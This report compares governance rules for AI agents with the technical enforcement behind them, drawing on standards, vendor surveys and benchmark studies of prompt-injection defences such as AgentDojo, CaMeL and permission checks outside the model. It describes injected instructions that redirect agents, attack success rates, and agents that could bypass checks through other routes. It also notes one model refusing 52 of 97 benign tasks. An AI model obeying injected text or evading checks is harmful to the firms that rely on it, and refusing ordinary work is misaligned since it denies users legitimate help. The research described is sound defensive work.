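The documents have become much more specific in three years. Under joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, each agent would have its own cryptographic identity, and a registry would list every authorised agent. A central service would check identity and permission at each request, and the company's systems would refuse any agent missing from the registry. For the most sensitive actions, the agent would receive a credential only when it needed one. It could never change its own privileges. These controls come close to meeting Anderson's first two requirements, that a monitor is always invoked and tamper-proof. The guidance offers less on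 his third, that the monitor is small enough to test completely.

A firm cannot learn from any of the documents what minimum access its agent needs. The minimum is easy to set for the invoice agent, because its owner knows in advance that it needs to read invoices and pay approved suppliers. It is harder to set for a research assistant, which a firm may ask to summarise contracts one day and to find out why sales fell the next. Booth and colleagues asked how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict.

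One answer is to grant access for each task as it arises. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, published in 2023, lets a program request permission for one specific action. The example in its specification is a payment of €123.50 to a named merchant. The invoice rule would fit this format well, because a token could allow one payment of a stated amount to an approved supplier, and the bank's server would refuse anything else.

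In the August post, NIST describes a drawback of narrow permissions. An agent with little access has to ask for more, and a person who gets a request every few minutes starts clicking "allow" without reading. Attackers already exploit this habit by sending people login requests until they approve one. NIST mentions approving a plan of actions in advance as a possible remedy. This would reduce the interruptions, but the user would have to judge the whole plan before seeing any results.

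According to the same post, narrow, temporary tokens that work with only one service are available today, but temporary access and minimal permanent privileges are still not used everywhere, even for people. Enforcement of this requirement lags mostly because of slow adoption, which began long before companies had agents.

### Whether standards leave mechanisms open on purpose

A defender of these documents could reply that they were never meant to specify mechanisms, because firms differ and technology changes. This is the usual argument for management-based regulation. The Orange Book shows the danger of too much detail, since networks soon made its criteria outdated. On this view, a payment check is outside the purpose of ISO/IEC 42001, so its absence is not a failure.

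This is a good defence of the two general documents from 2023. A management-system standard has to suit hospitals, banks and toy makers, most of which had no agents to restrict in 2023. It would be unfair to count every such standard as a rule written before the technical means to enforce it existed.

Flexibility is a weaker defence for the later documents. NIST describes its overlays as focused on implementation, so a preference for flexibility does not easily explain the absence of an agent draft. The EU planned from the start to add technical standards to its law and missed its own deadline. Booth and colleagues asked industry their question about least privilege because they wanted an answer. The six agencies name immature standards as a source of risk.

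A standard can also specify the result and let each firm choose the mechanism. For example, it could require that a payment above the approved limit fails even when the model requests it. An inspector could test this with one invoice, much as inspectors tested a boiler with water. Of the documents in the table, AIUC-1 comes closest to this approach. Some researchers are trying to go further by translating governance standards into checks that run while an agent works.

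A more detailed requirement that fits today's agents may make little sense for those of 2028. MCP's designers revised their authorization rules twice within eight months of introducing them. A legislature can't revise its rules that quickly, and even NIST has published only one outline in the 15 months since its concept paper on overlays. Requirements about results would probably stay useful longer than requirements about particular tokens or protocols, because a firm will still want its payment limit to be enforced after the technology behind it has changed.

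## Surveys of organisations that use AI agents

Surveys can show which rules and controls organisations report having in place. Much of the complaint that rules have outrun enforcement is based on a survey by Kiteworks, which sells controls on what people and AI agents can do with sensitive data. Kiteworks' *Data Security and Compliance Risk* (2025) gives the answers of 225 leaders in security, IT, compliance and risk, surveyed in the last quarter of 2025. Almost all worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees.

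### The gap in the first survey

Kiteworks reported on seven controls. It grouped three as governance, which it describes as watching what AI does, and three as containment, or stopping it.

| Control | What it could do for the invoice agent | In place | Missing | Kiteworks' group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | Have a person approve a payment | 59% | 41% | Governance |
| Continuous monitoring | Record or flag a payment | 58% | 42% | Governance |
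| Data minimisation | Give the agent only the data it needs | 56% | 44% | Governance |
| Input validation | Check an invoice's text before the agent uses it | 46% | 54% | Neither |
| Network isolation | Cut the agent off from other systems | 45% | 55% | Containment |
| Kill switch | Let staff shut the agent down | 40% | 60% | Containment |
| Purpose limits | Restrict the agent to authorised tasks | 37% | 63% | Containment |

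The governance controls average 57.7% and the containment controls 40.7%, a gap of 17 points. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 6.5 points on each figure, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

But none of the three governance controls is a written policy, a framework or a certificate, so the 17-point gap doesn't measure the difference between rules and enforcement. At most it measures the difference between controls that watch an agent and controls that can stop it, and even that depends on how Kiteworks sorted them. Human review can block a payment, and moving it to the second group reduces the gap to about 12 points. Data minimisation can also be enforcement, if the system refuses to give the agent data it doesn't need. If it moves too, only monitoring, at 58%, is left in the first group. The other six controls average 47%, which reduces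 the gap to 11 points, and the most common control is then one that can stop an agent.

The containment controls are also an imperfect measure of enforcement. A kill switch works only if somebody notices the problem in time, and by then the $9,000 may already be gone. Purpose limits are the closest control to a payment check, but a firm that checks payments and doesn't limit the agent's other tasks might reasonably answer yes or no when asked whether it has purpose limits.

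The published percentages also don't show how many organisations have one control without the other. If 58% monitor their AI and 40% have a kill switch, the share that monitors without a kill switch could be anywhere from 18% to 58%.

Another result in the same survey comes closer to comparing rules with enforcement, though it concerns company data in general. Kiteworks found that 86% of organisations had protocols for finding and classifying sensitive data, but only 39% could enforce the labels consistently wherever the data went. Another 34% had partial coverage, so they count as having a protocol but not as enforcing it. Comparing the existence of any protocol with complete enforcement makes a large gap almost inevitable.

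Kiteworks' *Your AI Agent Will Eventually Misbehave. Can You Stop It?* (2026) suggests that monitoring is more common because logging satisfies auditors and requires no change to a system's architecture. This is plausible, but Kiteworks offers no survey data to support it. The article also recommends kill switches and purpose limits, and presents the company's own platform as an example of the right approach.

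### The second survey

Kiteworks ran another survey, with 459 respondents, in the second quarter of 2026. The company's *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026) gives comparable figures for four of the controls.

| | Late 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | 59% | 30% |
| Monitoring | 58% | 31% |
| Purpose limits | 37% | 26% |
| Kill switch | 40% | 21% or 30% |
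| Average of review and monitoring | 58.5% | 30.5% |
| Average of purpose limits and kill switch | 38.5% | 23.5% or 28% |
| Gap | 20 points | 7 or 2.5 points |

The gap nearly closes because the two governance figures are lower by far more than the other two. All four figures are lower, so the smaller gap does not mean that more organisations can stop their agents.

Kiteworks gives two figures for the kill switch, 21% in the text and 30% in a chart. The text describes the 21% as organisations with an automated mechanism. According to a note under the chart, the 30% refers to a "formal documented capability" to shut an agent down, and an organisation may have the document without tested automation. If both descriptions are right, the 30% partly measures governance rather than technical enforcement. The smaller gap of 2.5 points could also be due to chance.

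Kiteworks concluded that the gap had "widened, not narrowed". It used "gap" to mean the share of organisations without a control, and that share rose for kill switches and purpose limits. It rose even more for human review, from 41% to 70%.

It is hard to believe that half the organisations with human review abandoned it in about six months. There are better explanations:

- **Different organisations.** Only 4% of respondents to the first survey reported no use of AI. In the second, 36% had not deployed any, but they still count in the percentages. If none of them had the controls, the figures among organisations with AI would be about 47% for human review, 48% for monitoring, 41% for purpose limits, and 33% or 47% for a kill switch. The gap would then be 11 or 4 points.
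- **Different places.** Half of the second sample came from the European Union and the United Kingdom, and another third from North America. The first covered eight regions, in which adoption varied widely. Australian respondents, for example, were well ahead of the average.
- **Different questions.** The first survey had a broad category of continuous monitoring. The 31% in the second is for monitoring that looks for unusual behaviour by AI. The first survey had a separate figure for detecting anomalies with AI, and that was only 40%.

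The two surveys therefore don't show a trend. The second also isn't a clean replication of the first, because it didn't use the same questions with a new sample chosen in the same way. In both surveys, purpose limits are less common than review or monitoring, but the size of the gap varies too much to support a general claim.

Some of the second survey's figures also contradict one another. Kiteworks reports that 33% of organisations forward logs of AI's access to data to a central system, but that only 29% keep any such logs. It acknowledges this error and blames the wording of the question. It reports in one place that 27% can produce a complete audit record within a business day, and in another that 50% can. Kiteworks discloses in both reports that it used AI to analyse the data and help write the text.

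Respondents may not know the answers either. In the second survey, 49% could not name their organisation's log management system without asking a colleague, and 41% could not name the standard that auditors use to assess it. People unsure of these basics may also be wrong about whether their organisation's kill switch works, especially since 23% of organisations with AI in production had never tested theirs.

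### Governance compared with deployment

Most other surveys compare governance with the spread of agents and find that governance lags. Deloitte, which sells advice on AI, surveyed 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries. Only 21% said their organisation had a mature governance model for agents, while 74% expected their organisation to be using agents at least moderately by 2027. Because the 74% is a forecast, organisations still have some time to catch up.

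Deloitte's examples of mature governance include limits on what an agent may decide alone, real-time monitoring and audit trails. A company with an excellent written policy but none of these would presumably not count as mature. Deloitte's 21% figure therefore combines rules, verification and enforcement, and readers can't tell from it which of these the other companies lack.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry group, has published several surveys on agents, often with vendors. One from January 2026 had 228 respondents in IT and security. According to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), 67% of their organisations used agents to automate tasks, and only 15% had no agents in production. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% could not clearly tell an agent's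 activity from a person's. The survey's sponsor was Aembit, which sells identity controls for software, according to Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026). In another survey, commissioned by the identity company Strata, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found that 84% of respondents doubted they could pass an audit of their agents' behaviour or access. The 68% and 84% results both concern verification and suit the sponsors' business.

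A review rule that exists before an agent does can still fail to govern it if the review is too slow. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes interviews that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, held with 154 executives. Some of their organisations still used review procedures designed for six-month IT projects. When a two-week experiment had to wait a month for approval, some teams stopped asking for it.

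### Surveys that cover both rules and controls

Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), a survey that the security vendor Netskope distributes, asks the most direct question about enforcement. To enforce their rules on AI, 31% of organisations relied mainly on written policies and employees' compliance, while 23% said they mainly enforced the rules at the point of action and 11% had nothing. This supports the view that many organisations have rules without technical enforcement. But the answers cover AI in general, so some may concern employees pasting secrets into a chatbot rather than agents.

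In the same survey, 91% of organisations discovered what an agent had done only after it had acted. That is difficult to reconcile with the Cloud Security Alliance's other survey, from April 2026. There, 53% let agents handle low-risk tasks alone but required human review for riskier ones, 24% kept a person involved in most tasks, and only 13% let agents work fully autonomously. When an agent exceeded its permitted scope, 38% required human approval for the action and 24% required a log entry, so blocking was more common than recording in these cases, the reverse of what Kiteworks found.

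Respondents may have been describing only the agents they knew about, and unknown agents are unlikely to have a human reviewer. In the April survey, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) also found that 82% of organisations had unknown agents in their systems and that 65% had experienced an incident involving agents in the past year.

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, comes closest to an academic survey of both policies and controls. It uses a survey of business leaders that HAI conducted with the consulting firm McKinsey. The share of organisations with no policy on responsible AI fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. In the survey, 44% considered the risk of autonomous or unintended actions by AI relevant, and 29% were actively reducing it.

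The 89% of organisations with a policy may have one on any aspect of AI, while the 29% were acting to reduce one specific risk, which most organisations did not consider relevant. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't measure unenforced rules. If all of that 29% considered the risk relevant, about two thirds of the organisations that considered it relevant were acting on it. Acting on it could mean training staff or writing another policy, so this figure doesn't isolate technical enforcement either.

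McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) draws on the same survey of about 500 organisations, so it is not independent confirmation. McKinsey reads the results as showing that technical and risk management capabilities are ahead of governance. Only about a third of organisations reached the third of four maturity levels in strategy, governance, or agent governance and controls. This is compatible with Kiteworks' apparently opposite finding, because McKinsey's technical category covers data and technology for AI in general, and McKinsey scores agent controls together with agent governance.

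Some organisations seem to lack usable mechanisms. In the Stanford figures, 36% of respondents named gaps in tools and controls as a main obstacle to using agents at full scale, while 62% named security and risk concerns and 38% named technical limitations.

### How many organisations have a policy

Rules can be ahead of technical enforcement only if most organisations have them. Survey results on this depend on who answers and what counts as a policy.

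The Alliance and the agent security vendor Zenity surveyed 445 IT and security professionals. Zenity (2026) saw a significant gap between regulatory alignment and readiness in practice. Yet according to Claw Times, which relays the Alliance's figures, only 31% of respondents had formally adopted a policy on agents. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026), in *Governing at Machine Speed*, argue that organisations have invested heavily in documents and built almost nothing to enforce them. But they also cite IBM's 2026 study of data breaches, which suggests that many organisations lack the documents too, since 68% of breached organisations had no AI governance policy.

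| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI and McKinsey | Business leaders in several regions, excluding China | Any responsible-AI policy | 89% |
| Cloud Security Alliance and Zenity | IT and security professionals | An agent policy, at least partly documented | 50% |
| The same survey | The same people | A formally adopted agent policy | 31% |
| IBM, cited by Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi | Organisations that had suffered a data breach | Any AI governance policy | 32% |
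| AWS, cited by Markovic | European businesses, including small ones | A documented approach to responsible AI | 24% |

General AI policies may well be more common than technical controls on agents, but policies written specifically for agents don't appear to be. In Kiteworks' first survey, 37% of organisations had purpose limits and 40% had kill switches, slightly more than the 31% with a formal agent policy in the Alliance's survey. Because the surveys used different samples, this comparison doesn't establish which is more common.

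Whether human review counts as governance or enforcement changes the result even more. In the Alliance's April survey, the two groups with regular human review add up to 77%. Counting that as governance puts governance far ahead of every containment control that Kiteworks measured, while counting it as enforcement puts enforcement far ahead of formal agent policies. The classification should depend on whether the system waits for the reviewer, which none of these surveys tested.

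Rules and controls may also grow together. In Kiteworks' first survey, organisations that the EU's AI Act did not affect were 22 to 33 points behind on major AI controls, and 72% of them had no purpose limits. This could mean that the law encourages enforcement, or that the companies it covers are larger and already had more controls. The second survey gives the legal explanation less support, because European organisations were under-represented among the highest scorers. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), in a study with Google Cloud, found that organisations with comprehensive policies were nearly twice as likely to report early adoption of agents, perhaps because careful companies do more of everything.

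### What organisations spend

Kiteworks based its claim that organisations have "invested in watching" on how many had each control, not on how much they had spent. Kiteworks also asked in its first survey which controls organisations planned to add, which is a better guide to where their money might go. More planned to add purpose limits (39%) and kill switches (34%) than monitoring (24%) or human review (23%). If they had all carried out their plans, the gap in adoption between these two pairs of controls would have shrunk from 20 percentage points to 7. Kiteworks expected many of the plans to fail, but its second survey can't show how many did because it covered a different sample.

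The second survey asked about budgets, but only for cybersecurity as a whole. Organisations that spent at least a quarter of their IT budget on cybersecurity scored 39.7 out of 100 on Kiteworks' index of security controls, compared with 39.2 for the full sample. Budget share is a poor measure of money spent, since an organisation that devotes a quarter of a small IT budget to cybersecurity may spend less than one that devotes a tenth of a large budget.

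Stanford HAI reports that 41% of organisations with revenue of at least $30 billion expected to spend $25 million or more on responsible AI, while most of those with revenue under $1 billion expected to spend less than $5 million. These sums cover specialist staff, technical systems and legal services. McKinsey found higher maturity among organisations that spent at least $25 million, but these organisations also tend to be larger. None of these surveys separates money spent on rules from money spent on enforcing them, so they do not show whether organisations spend more on governance than on enforcement.

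## Tests of technical enforcement for AI agents

Surveys record which controls organisations have, but seldom show whether those controls work. Researchers test the controls by giving an agent ordinary tasks, planting malicious instructions in what it reads and counting the attacks that succeed. Their results help show whether enforcement lags because no one has built a mechanism that works or because firms haven't installed mechanisms that do.

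Many of the tests use AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated banking, travel, office and Slack messaging systems. Combining these tasks with attackers' goals gives 949 test cases for attacks. Researchers usually report the share of attacks that succeed and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes. They need both figures because a program that refused every action would stop every attack but complete no tasks.

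### Whether models can resist injected text

Developers have made models much harder to mislead. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, working as a browser agent, resisted every attack across 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. The newer rate is low, but criminals can easily repeat an attack. If this rate held outside the laboratory, an attacker who tried 15 times at each of 1,000 firms would get through at about 20 of them.

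Results also vary with the setting. VentureBeat describes tests of the older Opus 4.6 from February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attacks failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance that at least one attack had succeeded by the 200th attempt was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

Even an attack with a small chance of success is more likely to work at least once if it is repeated. If each attempt independently had a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, the chance over 200 attempts would be 87%. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists an attack once will often resist it again. Under this formula, a breach of Opus 4.6 would have been almost certain by the 200th attempt.

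In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). It expects to keep strengthening its defences, as people must against online scams. In March, OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) added that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which makes it risky to rely on spotting suspicious text. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by Google researchers, likewise assumes that language models cannot reliably resist injection.

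National cyber agencies take a similar view. The Record quotes David C as calling prompt injection a "residual risk", and in joint guidance on the Australian Cyber Security Centre's website, the six agencies advise against ever giving agents broad or unrestricted access. Anthropic's results are the best evidence for a more optimistic view, but a 2.0% attack success rate is still too high for an agent that can transfer all the money out of a bank account.

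*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) explains that an attacker who can keep adapting will eventually get past a defence that works only most of the time. A correctly built monitor outside the model limits the attacker to what the policy permits, however easily the model is misled.

### Permission checks outside the model

Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, put a check of this kind between an agent and its tools. A payment goes through these steps:

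1. The model proposes a payment and states its purpose, such as paying a bill.
2. A policy engine, which is an ordinary program, checks that the agent may use this tool for this purpose. It also checks that the agent has taken any required earlier step, such as reading the account balance.
3. The engine looks at where the recipient's account number came from. If the number appears only in untrusted text, the engine refuses the payment.
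4. If every check passes, the engine issues a signed permit for one payment, valid for 30 seconds.
5. A gateway verifies the permit and forwards the request to the payment tool.

Each refusal lowers the agent's trust score. Under the default settings, three refusals in a row cost the agent all its permissions.

Suresh and Gao tested the system on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, which has 1,054 attacked tasks.

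| Test | Model | Attacks succeeding without AgentCap | Attacks succeeding with it | Fall in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 2.0 points |

Each check took less than 0.2 milliseconds. The attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o either got through gaps in the policies or targeted the wording of the agent's reply, which a check on tools doesn't cover.

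Suresh and Gao got these good results with policies they wrote by hand from the list of tools and the task descriptions. They fixed the policies before the test, so they could not adjust them to the results, but a firm rarely has a complete list of what its staff will ask an agent to do. In another system, Progent, a language model writes a policy for each request. In the GPT-4o test on AgentDojo, Progent stopped about as many attacks as AgentCap, but the agent completed 68% of ordinary tasks with Progent, compared with 78% with AgentCap.

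Blocking an action can also help an agent finish its work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out that a forbidden change may go through without an error message and spoil the task. The four handwritten checks in *Reason Less, Verify More* raised GPT-4o mini's success on airline customer service tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%, according to *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026). An agent can recover from a refusal if it learns the reason. In *SecureClaw* (2026), letting the agent continue after a refusal raised task completion by 16 points on one benchmark, with no increase in successful attacks.

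Simple permission checks add only minor delays. In SecureClaw, looking up a policy took about 15 milliseconds, and a distributed version of the check took about 149. A language model's response takes 500 to 2,000 milliseconds, according to the study.

### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, a design from 2025, prevents untrusted text from determining the agent's actions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes its two models. A privileged model sees the user's request but none of the documents, and writes a short program setting out the steps. A quarantined model reads the documents and supplies the values the program needs, but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the firm's policies before every tool call.

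If a manager asks the invoice agent to pay this month's invoices, the program might fetch each invoice, use the quarantined model to extract the amount and account number, and make the payment. A hidden instruction to email the customer list has no effect, because the program contains no email step. Hidden text could still cause the quarantined model to return the wrong account number, so the firm also needs a policy that blocks payments to unapproved accounts.

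*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all AgentDojo attacks. The drawback is that the privileged model must plan without seeing the data. In the original study's main result, the agent completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. Yu and colleagues report losses of 3 to 32 percentage points across six model set-ups.

In 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on groups of agents in which one agent hands work to several specialists. They adapted AgentDojo's 97 tasks and 949 attacks and used five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL. Protecting each agent individually reduced this to 0.2%. Some attacks still succeeded because CaMeL's separation did not always carry over from one agent to the next. An extended version, multi-CaMeL, maintains the separation between agents and stopped every attack in the tests.

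The drop in performance was larger on a second benchmark of 112 professional tasks without attacks. Using CaMeL on individual agents reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. The reduction from CaMeL on individual agents was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, so better models may make the design more practical. The researchers left CaMeL's optional policies off, so these figures measure only the effect of separating instructions from data. CaMeL probably also adds more delay than a permission check, since the quarantined model may have to respond separately for each document.

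*SPA* (2026) shows that stopping the last few attacks can greatly reduce how many ordinary tasks an agent completes. SPA also plans before it reads, and can add information-flow control, which labels data by trust level and keeps untrusted data out of the details of sensitive actions. In the most useful configuration without this control, four of the 949 attacks succeeded. With the control, none did, but the agent completed only 29% of ordinary tasks instead of 53%. Few firms would give up almost half of an agent's useful work to stop those four attacks, though a bank might for a few very large transfers.

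### Rules about sequences of actions

Some rules depend on what the agent did earlier, like Schneider's ban on sending messages after reading a file. A firm might similarly forbid an agent that has read customer records from writing to an outside address. A check that looks at one action at a time can't enforce these rules.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents an early language for such rules. Each rule specifies a triggering event, the conditions to check and what to do if they hold. The customer records rule is triggered when the agent tries to send a message. If the agent has read a customer record and the recipient is outside the firm, the system stops the agent or asks a person.

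Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec, a language for writing rules for AI agents, in three settings. It caught more than 90% of a programming agent's unsafe actions in a test with 750 risky requests. A household robot carried out none of the hazardous instructions, but the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. A vehicle obeyed the rules in all eight driving scenarios. The checks added only milliseconds. These 2025 results show that useful rules can be written in AgentSpec, but the researchers wrote them from descriptions of the same risks used in the tests. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules from examples, the rules caught 87% of the risky code.

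Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, define a policy more generally, as a function of the agent's identity, its actions so far, the action it proposes and a record shared by all the firm's agents. The function returns the probability that the proposed action would break the rule. For messages to outsiders, they suggest calculating this probability by dividing the highest sensitivity level of any data the agent has read by the highest level on the scale.

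Suppose a firm rates data from 0 to 4, gives customer records a 3 and refuses any action that scores 0.7 or more. The checker would handle one task as follows:

| Proposed action | Highest level recorded so far | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a public product manual | 0 | 0 | Allow |
| Email the manual to an outside address | 0 | 0 | Allow |
| Read a customer record | 0 | 0 | Allow, then record level 3 |
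| Email a colleague | 3 | 0 | Allow |
| Email an outside address | 3 | 0.75 | Refuse |

The checker needs to store only the highest level so far, not the customer's details, and it updates that level after each read. It blocks the last email regardless of its content, so it would also block a note confirming a meeting. This overblocking is to be expected from Schneider's result. The firm could have the checker pause and ask a person instead, but this would cause more interruptions.

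The rule must also cover agents that work together. If the first agent hands the customer record to a second, the second agent's history must include that transfer. Kaptein and colleagues list what to pass between agents as an open problem.

When several policies apply to the same action, Kaptein and colleagues combine the policies' scores π₁, π₂ and so on into the probability that the action breaks at least one policy, 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…, which assumes that the risks are independent. Three policies that each give 0.3 produce 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66, so several low scores can lead to a refusal that no single policy would have caused. The framework has no experimental results yet, and a firm would need records of real violations to know whether a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of a violation.

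*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) presents AgenticRei, a prototype that adds exceptions and duties. A firm could ban the export of all regulated data, and the system would work out which files belong in that class. The firm could then override the ban with a permission for agents that hold a credential from the compliance office. The prototype refuses an action if no rule permits it, or if the check fails or takes too long. It logs the rule that applied, the time taken, the issuers of any credentials and a code that identifies the policy version.

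AgenticRei can also attach a duty to a permitted action, such as telling the head of security about newly installed software. If the agent misses the deadline, the system raises an alert. Unlike the ban, which is technical enforcement, the duty is closer to verification, because the software is already on the machine when the alert goes out. Each decision took less than 10 milliseconds. Joshi and colleagues demonstrated the prototype with examples but did not run an attack benchmark, so the share of attacks it would block is unknown.

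Sapien is the best recent test of rules about sequences of tool calls. Before the agent starts, a separate model writes a policy for the task, using only the user's request and the tool descriptions. If the user asks to refund whoever sent money last week, the policy requires the agent to list the transactions first. The agent may then pay only a sender and an amount on that list. A program checks every call against the policy.

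Tiffany and colleagues used a stricter test than most. They assumed an attacker already controlled the agent completely and asked whether any sequence of actions the policy allowed could achieve the attacker's goal. They compared Sapien with a simple list of allowed tools for each task.

| | AgentDojo | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 97, mostly short | 108, mostly long |
| Attacks | 949 | 212 |
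| Ruled out by the list of tools | 83–87% | 32% |
| Ruled out by Sapien | 93–95% | 65% |
| Ordinary work lost with Sapien | 1 to 5 tasks | Up to 4% |
| Time to write the policy | 43–100 seconds | 148 seconds |

The AgentDojo ranges cover four models, and the Toolathlon figures are for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Most checks took less than a millisecond, but writing the policy was slow. The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without it.

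More than 80% of the attacks that remained possible on each benchmark depended on the meaning of a text. A program can confirm that an email is going to Alice, but not that it summarises her colleague's notes faithfully. Sapien can use a language model to judge this, but the researchers counted such checks as passed in their security test because an attacker might mislead that model too.

General-purpose tools are also hard to check against rules. A program can compare a payment tool's recipient and amount with a rule, but a tool that runs any command can do almost anything. *LEANGUARD* (2026) refuses commands whose effects it can't predict, and tools of this kind accounted for 13% of the calls it stopped in one test. Tiffany and colleagues switched off Toolathlon's tool for running Python code. An invoice agent would hardly need such tools, but a programming agent does, so its owner may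 have to rely on isolating the computer it works on.

### From written policy to working check

A firm still has to decide which of its written rules to turn into checks. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) proposes a method for requirements from standards such as ISO/IEC 42001. The firm first restates each requirement to specify who acts, what they do, what the action affects, under what condition, what the system decides, what evidence it keeps and who is responsible. A requirement suits a run-time check if the system can observe the relevant facts before the action, the rule is definite, and a later correction would come too late.

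Koch applies the method to a purchasing agent. A program can restrict orders to approved suppliers and hold purchases above €5,000 until a person approves them. The requirement to rank suppliers fairly is left to audits and human review, because "fair" is too open to interpretation. Koch has not tested the method on a working agent, but the method's results agree well with those of the tests.

NOMOS automates part of the translation by having a language model turn a written policy into candidate rules, which an ordinary program then checks for faults. Faults affected 37% of the candidates from an airline's policy and 13% of those from a retailer's. One rule required the agent to confirm a customer's identity before taking any action, which blocked the tools it needed for that check.

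After these repairs, the checks reduced the share of the agent's changes to bookings and other records that broke the policy in simulated customer service. That share fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer, and the agent completed at least as many tasks as before. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, no money reached an attacker's account in 288 attacked runs, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 79% to 71%. The checks refused one payment for a genuine bill because the account number appeared only in the bill. Real firms would have this problem with every new supplier until someone approved the account.

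Koch's criteria and the test results suggest the following classification:

| Requirement | Can a program enforce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay only approved suppliers, up to a fixed amount | Yes, now | The recipient and amount are known before payment |
| Hold large purchases until a person approves | Yes, now | The program can wait, though the person may not look carefully |
| Confirm a customer's identity before changing a booking | Yes, now | The system knows whether the agent has done so |
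| Send nothing outside after reading customer records | At a cost | It also blocks harmless messages |
| Keep untrusted text out of the details of sensitive actions | At a cost | Many ordinary tasks need those details |
| Give the agent only the access each task needs | At a cost | Writing a policy takes time, and some policies are too strict |
| Summarise a document faithfully | Needs human judgement | The answer depends on meaning |
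| Rank suppliers fairly | Needs human judgement | People disagree about what is fair |

The technology to cap an agent's payments already exists, so the low rates of purpose limits in the surveys are at least partly due to firms not installing available controls. When enforcing a requirement has drawbacks, a firm may reasonably decide against using a mechanism that works. When a requirement needs human judgement, a better monitor is unlikely to help, although a program can still make the agent stop and ask a person.

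*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* finds that human approval helps only after a fixed check has removed the clear violations, because people stop reading approval requests when they get too many. Limiting how many requests an agent may send can prevent an attacker from wearing reviewers down.

### What laboratory tests leave out

A benchmark score depends heavily on which attacks the benchmark uses. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates new attacks as well as using a fixed list. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defence, the fixed attacks succeeded 50.4% of the time and the generated ones 34.7%. A determined criminal could succeed more often than either by studying one firm's defences for weeks. Suresh and Gao leave testing against attackers who adapt to AgentCap for future work.

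The tests also no longer suit some models. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in the study by Peters-Gill and colleagues without CaMeL, so CaMeL could not improve its score. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks even when they contained no attack. The researchers suspect that it associated the simulated setting with prompt injection. If so, its score is weak evidence of how often it would refuse ordinary office work.

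The tests also assume that every action goes through the check, which was Anderson's first requirement. In an office, an agent might bypass the check by using a browser, a saved password or an old program to reach the same account. Someone also has to label the sensitive data and trusted sources correctly. A laboratory can label a few dozen tools in advance, but a large firm may have thousands of unsorted files.

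None of these benchmarks measures what employees do when a check keeps refusing legitimate work. Koch expects people to bypass controls that make a system unusable. Firms can look for wrongful refusals before they switch a check on. Kaptein and colleagues recommend that firms at first only log what a new policy would have refused. Yu and colleagues replayed old transcripts through their rules and found that one rule, still in development, would have refused 95.9% of the relevant calls in tasks the agent had completed successfully.
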